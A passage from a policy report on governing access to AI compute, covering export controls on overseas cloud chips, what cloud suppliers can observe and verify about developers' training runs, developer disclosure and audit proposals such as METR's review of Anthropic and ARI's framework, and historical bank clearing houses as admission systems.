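A data centre that provided this amount of compute to covered companies before 19 November has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. After that, it may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. The public can comment until 19 January, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the comment period does not postpone anyone's duty to comply.

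The firm also warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the information they now need. A data centre might have a three-year contract that does not require the customer to name its own clients. It would have to renegotiate within weeks or stop serving the customer and risk being sued.

If a Chinese company already rents most of a data centre, applying for a licence could also draw attention to what BIS regards as a past violation of the older control.

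### The Remote Access Security Act

It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. Congress gave BIS authority over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but a customer who rents a chip never receives it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported new legislation on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

That legislation, the Remote Access Security Act, would bar foreign entities from using controlled items remotely, such as through the cloud, without a BIS licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Because the bill covers remote access itself, it could also apply to chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

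The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there months later. WilmerHale described it as a proposal on 18 November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

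If the bill became law, it would give licences for remote access a firmer legal basis, but the licences would still be for foreign customers. The bill would not make suppliers examine developers' safety practices.

### Do the rules ever depend on safety?

*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by Katten, another law firm, says that the need for a licence under the November rule "turns on the end customer". A data centre in Japan would come under the rule if a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s there, however carefully the company tested its models, but not if an American developer rented 100,000 chips there, even if it tested nothing. The harms that BIS wants to prevent, however, are close to those that worry AI safety researchers. BIS mentions that advanced models could assist with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

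This makes sense for a rule aimed at foreign militaries, because a well-tested model can still be useful to an army. It also means the rule cannot replace safety oversight of the largest US developers.

Some parts of the US rules do concern conduct. The recommender exemption depends on what kind of system the customer uses the chips for, but not on the developer's precautions. A better example is the conditions for validated end users, companies that could receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, such a company needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them. It also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so.

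The validated end-user programme for data centres made access to chips depend on how a company behaved, but its standards applied only to the company that received the chips and ran the data centre. An operator could have excellent locks and guards while its tenant trained a model without testing it. The November rule abolished this programme, though the general validated end-user programme remains.

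#### The European Union

The EU regulates developers directly. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to the model and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

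These duties do concern safety, and compute determines which developers have them. But the Act does not require a cloud company to check that a developer has complied before renting it chips. If a developer failed to evaluate its model, the Commission would act against the developer, who could keep using the chips in the meantime.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, with its AI Security Institute testing models that developers agree to share. The UK does not appear to have a law that makes compute suppliers ask about those tests. In November 2025 the government introduced a cyber security bill that would place duties on large data centres. These duties concern the security of the data centres and their services, so a data centre could comply without knowing whether its tenants develop AI.

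#### China

China comes closest to an exception. Developers whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so it is broader than AI safety in the usual sense and has quite different aims.

Rules that took effect in January 2023 for systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video also require app stores to verify that the developer has done its security assessment and registration. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

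An app store in China therefore has to do much of what the cloud company in the opening case did voluntarily. It asks the developer for evidence of an assessment and can turn the developer away. But this happens only when the developer wants to offer its model to the public, after the model has been trained. A developer that used its model only internally would never have to pass the check.

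## What can a supplier see of a developer's work?

A cloud supplier can see how many chips a developer uses, for how long, and roughly how heavily. It usually can't see the developer's code, data or models. A chip supplier sees even less after the sale, unless it runs monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which mainly shows where the chips are and whether they are genuine.

### Four roles for suppliers

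Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

To secure a data centre, the supplier guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and runs firewalls. It needs to know who enters and what crosses its network, but nothing about the model the developer is training. Heim and colleagues think these measures stop most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. The developer also has to protect its own software and staff accounts.

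Record keeping mostly uses data that the supplier already collects to bill its customers. If an AI system later caused an accident, investigators could use the records to trace who had trained it and when.

To verify a developer's claim that it is training several small models, a supplier can compare the claim with how the chips are behaving. Some checks need no technical data. For example, a supplier could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government of a large training run, and withhold the chips until it receives that proof.

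A supplier can enforce a rule by closing a customer's account, slowing it down or taking away some of its chips. To do this, the supplier needs to know which account to act on and why. But it can't yet stop one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work running, because that would require seeing the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues used interviews and suppliers' privacy policies to work out which data suppliers already hold.

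| Data | Does a cloud supplier hold it? | What it helps to establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | The size and type of the work | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
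| Chip and memory activity inside each server | Some suppliers do | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | What the developer is building | The supplier has nothing to check |

Some customers rent "bare metal", which means they run all the software on the servers themselves. The supplier then has less insight into each server, but it still controls the network between the servers.

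### Estimating the size of a training run

To convert chip-hours into FLOP, a supplier needs the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed they reach in practice. The earlier estimate for the developer in the opening case assumed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each chip, which is 40% of a peak speed of 10^15. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the 100,000 chips perform:

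100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The supplier knows from its own bills how many chips the developer used, of what type and for how many hours, but it is less certain of their utilisation. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. The bills alone give an upper limit of 7.8 × 10^26, which assumes an impossible 100% utilisation.

The supplier can better estimate how much work the chips have done by measuring the hardware's activity. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, though reading the counters may require the chip maker's software. Power use is easier to measure but gives a less exact estimate, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

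Published estimates of how many chips a developer needs vary with their assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Assuming a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the same utilisation and time give about 38,000 chips.

The result is a total for all the customer's jobs. The developer could have used its 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for one large training run, for ten runs a tenth of the size, or for answering users' questions. The total is even less informative for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours, whatever OpenAI was using them for.

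### Splitting a run between suppliers

Suppose the developer rents 25,000 chips from each of four suppliers for the same 90 days. Each supplier sees about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law requires suppliers to report only computation above 10^26 FLOP, none of them has to report, and someone would have to add their four records together to find that the whole run is three times the threshold.

The developer could also use the suppliers one after another. It would rent 100,000 chips from the first for 22.5 days, save the partly trained model and move it to the next. Each supplier would provide the same total amount of computing as before, but would see 100,000 chips working at once. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that suppliers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. A rule based on the rate would catch a developer that moves from supplier to supplier, but could still miss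 one that uses all four at the same time.

Heim and colleagues thought that splitting a training run among suppliers would be hard in practice. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to stay below it. Few companies can supply that much. The argument is weaker if the threshold is well above current models, because the next generation would exceed it by less. The run in the example is only about three times the threshold, so four suppliers are enough.

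Distance also makes it hard to split a training run across sites, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs needed all their chips in one place. That may be less true now, and the November 2026 export rule already counts linked data centres as one.

As with Nvidia's customer lists, pooling records works only if the developer uses the same name each time or each supplier checks who owns its customer. The suppliers could send their totals to a government agency to add up, so that they don't have to share commercially sensitive information with competitors.

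### Telling training from serving users

Developers also need chips to run a trained model for users, which AI companies call inference. A supplier can often tell inference from training by the chips' activity, even if it can't read the developer's code.

According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run in 2024 was likely to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. When a developer runs a service for users, chip use varies with demand, and questions and answers have to travel over the internet.

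*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the speed of the links between server racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. It suggests that AI agents could still send out text under a limit as low as 100 kilobytes per second, which is four million times slower. A device on the cable could check that traffic stays within the limit without reading the text.

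Published classification methods look accurate, but researchers tested them on much easier problems than recognising a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in telling ten types of AI model apart, using data from more than 3,000 workloads at a computing centre at MIT. In most such studies the researchers ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' work would vary more.

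A classifier with 95% accuracy could also raise many false alarms. Suppose a supplier handles 1,000 large workloads, of which 10 are frontier training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of workload would find nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 of the other 990 workloads. If the supplier reported every flagged workload to the government, about five out of six reports would be wrong.

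Heim and colleagues suggest using classification to check what customers say. The supplier would verify the customer's identity, ask what it planned to run and compare the answer with the chips' behaviour. If the two didn't match, or the classification was inconclusive, someone would investigate before reporting the customer.

A developer could try to hide a training run by adding internet traffic or using its chips less efficiently, but this costs money. If the developer in the example let utilisation fall from 40% to 30%, the same run would take 120 days instead of 90. A company in a close race might not accept the delay, but one that expected to be refused compute altogether might accept it.

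Changes in how developers train models may be a bigger problem. Developers now have a model attempt a problem many times and then train it on the results. The attempts are inference, so to a supplier they could look much like work for users, except that they lack the internet traffic users generate. Even that traffic is an imperfect guide, because a developer can train on its users' conversations. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* adds that rules based on training compute may become less effective if developers use much more inference once a model is in service.

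### What contracts and encryption hide

Suppliers generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data without permission, unless they must do so to keep the machines running or comply with the law. A supplier that opened a developer's files to check its safety tests could therefore break its contract. Developers have good reason to insist on this promise. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips and also competes with it, so Anthropic would not want Google's staff reading its training code.

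Heim and colleagues conclude that a supplier without that access can't verify which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

Confidential computing might let a developer prove selected facts about its work without revealing the rest. The developer runs the work in a protected part of the chip that even the data centre's operator can't read. The chip can then produce a signed record of those facts, such as which test ran and what score the model got. The supplier could check the signature without seeing the model or the test questions.

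In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that no one had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that confidential computing already allows some forms of verification but is probably not secure against every government. It also describes tamper-detecting meters for power use and traffic between chips. Operators could add these meters to existing machines, but they could not show what the chips were computing. According to the board, some experts think building stronger checks into the hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

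Another option is a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic and its collaborators have built a prototype, called FlashProve, that produces such proofs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing a proof took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. If a developer proved only one reply in a thousand, the proofs would add about 7% to the computing it needs.

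An outside examiner could use such proofs to check whether a developer was offering the public the same model the examiner had tested. But FlashProve covers a model's replies, not its training, and a proof that a model produced a reply doesn't show that the reply was harmless.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still treats verification technology as something the US needs to develop faster. Fist also co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute providers.

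### Accounting for all of a developer's compute

A developer knows far more about its own workloads than any supplier does. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose "verified compute allocation disclosure", in which AI companies regularly report publicly how they use their compute and an independent auditor checks the reports. They want companies to be able to show that they are slowing the development of more capable AI, but the same reports could help a supplier that wanted to set conditions on access.

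The company would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would include the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets, and for inference, it would record the model and the amount of text processed.

The company would then convert the different chips to a common unit and have both AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any job that helped make AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define and leaves many borderline cases.

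They give an example of the result for an imaginary company:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, then used for training | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the label was fair. Dean and Larsen want the company to face penalties for false reports.

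Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to check whether the company used the compute in its log as it claims and whether it has more compute that the log leaves out. Suppliers could help find the missing compute. The 100,000 chips in the example would run for 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the suppliers had billed for all of those hours but the developer's log added up to only 190 million, the auditor would know to ask about the other 26 million. The bills wouldn't show whether the developer had labelled a capabilities project as safety research.

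Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough against a company that tries to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure is an estimate, and no one has yet tested the system at a frontier developer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

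If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, a developer with a million H100s could conceal the use of 60,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform almost 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for a training run well above the threshold.

### What usage data leave out

Suppliers could see identical power use and chip-hours from two developers that each train a model with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If one developer finds that its model can help people make biological weapons and spends a month fixing the problem, while the other never tests for this, their suppliers could not tell which model was safer.

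Even a perfect breakdown of compute would not show whether a developer acts on its safety research. One developer could use 10% of its compute for safety research and ignore the results, while another used 4% and delayed a release because of what it found. Examining the model itself is not yet an alternative. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that outsiders can check the amount of compute and its division between training and inference now or soon, but that current techniques can't reliably verify the inner workings of frontier models.

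A supplier also learns little about a developer's finances from usage data. It knows whether the developer has paid its bills, but not whether the money came from customers or from a loan that will run out next month. A developer close to bankruptcy might even use more chips than usual while hurrying to finish a model it hopes will save the company.

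## What would a developer disclose, and who would examine it?

An admission system could require a developer to submit a file on its finances and safety practices. Developers already publish much of this information, but outsiders check little of the safety information. The examiner would need to be independent of both the developer and the suppliers, because the largest cloud suppliers compete with the developers they serve.

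### The financial part

#### Cash and committed spending

The file would start with how much cash the developer has and how much compute it has promised to buy. Anthropic has published more of this than most private developers, because US law requires a prospectus from a company that wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sent a draft to the SEC confidentially on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026).

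Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can swap for shares. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so a supplier that looked only at the net loss might wrongly think Anthropic was close to collapse.

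Anthropic's computing commitments are much less clear, because it redacted the total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion in potential spending with Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus. Reuters also reported that about 80% of that spending either could not be canceled or would be owed regardless of how much compute Anthropic used. That would be about $414 billion, more than three times Anthropic's cash. An examiner could ask for the full total, broken down by year and by whether Anthropic can cancel the spending.

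Outsiders know less about other developers. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until next year, and Google and Meta each report on the company as a whole, not separately on their AI laboratories.

#### Ownership and control

The examiner would need to know who can overrule a decision to delay a model, and which suppliers would lose money if the developer failed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as giving its founders control through a special share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the trust Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Suppliers' accounts can fill some gaps. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses Amazon's quarterly report to identify Amazon's $8 billion of notes and its option to invest up to $5 billion more.

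#### Insurance

The developer would list what its insurance policies cover, what they exclude and the most each would pay. A policy that excludes cyberattacks by AI agents would be little use to a hospital that lost its records in such an attack. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose this information or to carry any insurance.

#### Security if the company fails

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a developer went bankrupt, its security staff might leave while creditors pressed for a quick sale of its assets, including the weights. The developer's disclosure could include a plan, funded in advance, that names who would guard the weights and who could buy them.

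The plan need not be expensive. Suppose it took 100 security staff six months to complete a safe sale or delete the weights, and each was paid $500,000 a year. The developer would have to set aside $25 million for salaries, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's cash.

### Do a developer's finances affect safety?

The case for financial disclosure is that a developer short of money may cut its testing, and an insolvent one cannot pay for the harm it causes. Testing is probably a small part of a frontier developer's budget, so delaying a release costs more. Anthropic will owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, whether or not its next model is ready. A developer with several years of cash could afford a two-month delay to fix a dangerous model, but one with four months of cash might not survive it.

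But money does not make a developer careful. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over its research. A rich company that believes this has a strong reason to hurry and can afford more chips to do so.

Anthropic could pay $10 billion in damages from its cash, but the same judgment might bankrupt a smaller developer. Neither could pay for a pandemic that cost several trillion dollars. Cash and insurance therefore matter most for harms between these extremes, such as a cyberattack on a group of hospitals.

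Little direct evidence from frontier AI shows whether financial trouble leads to weaker testing, so financial disclosure is better used as a warning of financial pressure than as a measure of safety. If a developer is about to run out of money, the examiner could check more often whether it is skipping tests. Requiring a high minimum cash balance would be harder to justify, because it would shut out small developers and favour companies such as Google, which also supplies computing power.

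### The safety part

California's SB 53 already requires much of the safety disclosure from developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

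*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind the law. California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information on serious incidents and a response to AI that can fully automate AI research.

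Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach and also requires developers to undergo audits. An auditor could, for instance, check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. But a developer that promised very little could pass the audit without doing much testing.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a developer that dismissed its auditor wouldn't be breaking the law. Nvidia's signature doesn't commit it to withhold chips from a developer that does so.

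Securities filings also contain some safety information, because companies must warn investors about risks. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that using AI to speed up its research may make its models advance faster than its safety work. Investors can use this warning to judge the shares, but an examiner would also need to know how fast the research is going and which safety work is behind.

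The full file might look like this:

| Item | Risk it bears on | What developers already disclose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and committed compute | Pressure to release too early, or failure of the company | Anthropic's prospectus, without the total of its commitments | The total, and accounts from private developers |
| Ownership and supplier stakes | Owners overruling safety staff, and suppliers with a conflict of interest | Anthropic's prospectus and its investors' accounts | The same from private developers |
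| Insurance | Victims going unpaid | Nothing under SB 53 | Limits and exclusions |
| Security if the company fails | Theft or careless sale of models | Nothing under SB 53 | A plan with money set aside |
| Safety framework | No agreed point at which to stop | Public frameworks under SB 53 | A minimum standard |
| Capability tests | Release of a model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | Summaries at release | Full results, including for unreleased models |
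| Incidents | Repeated accidents | Reports to California | Enough detail to find the cause, and near misses |
| Security | Theft of weights | A description in the framework | Results of attempts by outsiders to break in |
| Internal use of models | Harm before any public release | Summaries sent to California | The records behind the summaries |
| Automation of research | Models advancing faster than safety work | Anthropic's public risk reports | A common measure that outsiders can check |

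The last two rows are especially important for a supplier because it provides the chips long before the public sees a model. A developer could use a new model internally for months to write code and run experiments, and a system that required evidence only at release would not cover that period.

### What examination finds that disclosure doesn't

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risk of its models automating research. Both times METR accepted that the risk was low but found something wrong with the report.

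In the first review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too badly framed to show much about the overall risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The second review compared the public and private versions of the August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report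 understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

#### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the August review as part of a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

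Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

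METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

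METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. A developer's progress could therefore double while its compute kept growing at the old rate, and suppliers would see nothing unusual in their usage records.

The study also shows why an examiner shouldn't rely on staff surveys. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

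### Who should examine the file?

#### The supplier's own staff

A cloud supplier's staff can already compare a developer's records with its cloud bills, but they would need very different skills to judge whether a test for biological risk was good enough. They would also have a conflict of interest. If Google's staff examined Anthropic, people could suspect them of failing it to harm a competitor or passing it to protect Google's investment.

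#### Hired auditors

An audit firm could employ the right experts and work for several developers. But if the developer chooses and pays the firm, the firm may lose that client by giving it a failing audit. Limiting the share of income an auditor can earn from one client would help, but there are few frontier developers. With a 20% limit, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least five clients, and Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover five developers.

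#### A joint industry body

Suppliers or developers could pay for a shared body that applies the same tests to everyone. A developer would then prepare one file instead of one for each supplier. The body could also afford specialists that a single neocloud couldn't. But its members would be judging their own customers or competitors, so it would need staff and a budget that they couldn't easily control.

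#### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a developer can follow a problem as it develops. For example, they may notice that staff have started using a model before its tests are finished. Anthropic has promised to host such evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who calls METR's study separate from that commitment but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

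METR is only partly independent of Anthropic. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on developers for access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also given it free use of their models. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back, but that would be harder if suppliers required an embedded evaluator as a condition of access to compute.

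The work also takes many people. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks and mainly covered one of the six safety items at one developer. If each of the others took as long, examining all six at five developers would take more than 800 person-weeks, or about 18 people working full-time for a year. Developers could easily afford this, but it might be hard to find 18 qualified people who don't already work for one of them.

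#### Government

A government can compel a developer to open its records, can protect the developer's secrets by law and can impose penalties. Its examiners don't rely on the developer for business or for an invitation to examine it, but they do depend on politicians for their budget, and the government may find it hard to match the salaries that AI companies pay. A government that can stop a model for unclear reasons may also create new problems.

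### The ARI framework

In August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law that would combine government examination with private audits. The proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

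Examiners would check separately whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal standards. For example, a developer that promised to test its models for cyberattack skills once a year, and did so, would pass the first check. It would fail the second if the standards required a test before each new model was used internally. Only the government would decide whether a framework was adequate.

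At first, the government would conduct every examination, because ARI thinks there is not yet a healthy market of independent auditors. If one emerged, each developer would choose an accredited auditor for each area of risk, and the government would examine the same areas. Later, a second auditor assigned by the government could take over most of the government's examinations, but the government would still conduct some in every area.

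Having two examiners makes it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a lenient one. If the developer's auditor found no problem and the assigned auditor found a serious one, the government would review the difference. Developers would also pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would cap each auditor's income from any one developer, require auditors to rotate, and limit their ability to take jobs at the developers they examine.

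Between examinations, developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of a major change, on the automation of their research. The reports would have to include figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that AI uses to work autonomously and the share of its output that people review. If AI made 10,000 changes to a developer's code and people read 300 of them, the share reviewed would be 3%. ARI would accept developers' own estimates of productivity only as a supplement to these figures.

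Under ARI's plan, only the government could impose binding consequences. In an emergency it could order a developer to stop, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A supplier could still set its own condition. For instance, it could ask for proof that the developer's filings and examinations were up to date, and so rely on the government's work instead of examining the developer itself.

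ARI's plan covers almost none of the financial part of the file. Its reports follow the quarterly schedule of company accounts, but they cover automated research. An admission system that used ARI's examiners for safety would also need accountants to examine cash, commitments and insurance.

### What the supplier should receive

Suppose Google asks for Anthropic's disclosure file before renting it more chips. The file would contain test scores for unreleased models and details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which Google could use to improve its own models. It would also show what Anthropic has agreed to buy from Amazon and when those contracts end. Knowing this could help Google charge Anthropic more.

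Anthropic has already refused to share some of this with the public. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and McCandlish wrote that publishing it could give them a "roadmap". Giving this material to Google would create the same risk. Even if Google never misused the material, Anthropic would have a reason to leave things out of a file it knew a competitor would read.

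The examiner should therefore read the complete file and send the supplier only a pass or fail, the date, what the examination covered and when the result expires. In the opening case, the cloud company might learn that the developer had passed on finances and safety and that both results were valid for six months. If the developer failed, the examiner would tell it why and normally give it time to fix the problem before telling the supplier.

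With so little information, the supplier can't tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one and has to trust the examiner. ARI's plan to have the government inspect auditors' work would offer one check. The public would also need a summary of the findings, or it would have even less information than it had with METR's report.

Some findings are too uncertain to grade as pass or fail. If a rule barred developers from more than doubling their earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic could not show whether Anthropic had complied, because the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. An examiner could judge much more clearly whether a developer finished its tests before using a model internally, reported every serious incident and counted its survey answers correctly.

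## How have other industries run their own admission systems?

Banks, stockbrokers, nuclear power companies and shops that take cards have all had to disclose information, and often submit to examination, to use something they share with others. These admission systems have sometimes dealt with problems that a government had missed or couldn't act on. They have been strongest where members would suffer from one another's failures or where a government could step in. In the best-documented case, companies that had stayed out of the system caused the worst trouble.

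### Bank clearing houses

The fullest record comes from American clearing houses in the decades before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. A clearing house was a private association of a city's banks. By the 1900s, some clearing houses examined their member banks, lent to them in a crisis and could exclude them.

#### What access was worth

When a customer deposits a check drawn on another bank, the two banks have to settle it. Around 1850 New York's banks did this by sending porters to one another with bundles of checks, and they paid what they owed only on Fridays. From October 1853 they met in one room every day instead. If a bank brought $50,000 of checks drawn on the other banks, and they brought $45,000 drawn on it, the bank collected the $5,000 difference. On the first day, the members exchanged about $22.6 million of checks and needed only about $1.3 million to settle them.

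A bank or trust company outside the association could clear only through a member. The member had to honour the outsider's checks as its own. It could end the arrangement by giving notice, which took effect after the next morning's exchange, so an outsider could lose its access to clearing in about a day.

Members also trusted each other to pay large daily balances. James Forgan, president of the First National Bank of Chicago, explained in a speech that this gave every bank an interest in the others' honesty, and that a member's failure would also shake public confidence in the rest (Forgan 1912, *Clearing House Bank Examinations*).

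#### When published statements failed

New York's clearing house published weekly figures on its members' loans, cash and deposits. In Chicago, banks gave the clearing-house committee copies of the statements they made to federal or state officials five times a year. Chicago's system required disclosure but not examination, and it failed badly in December 1905.

John Walsh ran three Chicago banks and lent much of their money to his own businesses. According to Forgan, those loans had used up all $3.5 million of the banks' capital and surplus and 44% of their $27 million in deposits. One bank held 19 loans of $90,000 each to borrowers who did not exist. The same clerk had signed all the notes and labelled each in red ink.

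Federal examiners had seen the notes and reported them. But the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulated national banks, had limited powers. For example, the law treated a debt as bad only if it was unsecured and its interest was six months overdue. The clearing house relied on the bank's statements, which showed none of this.

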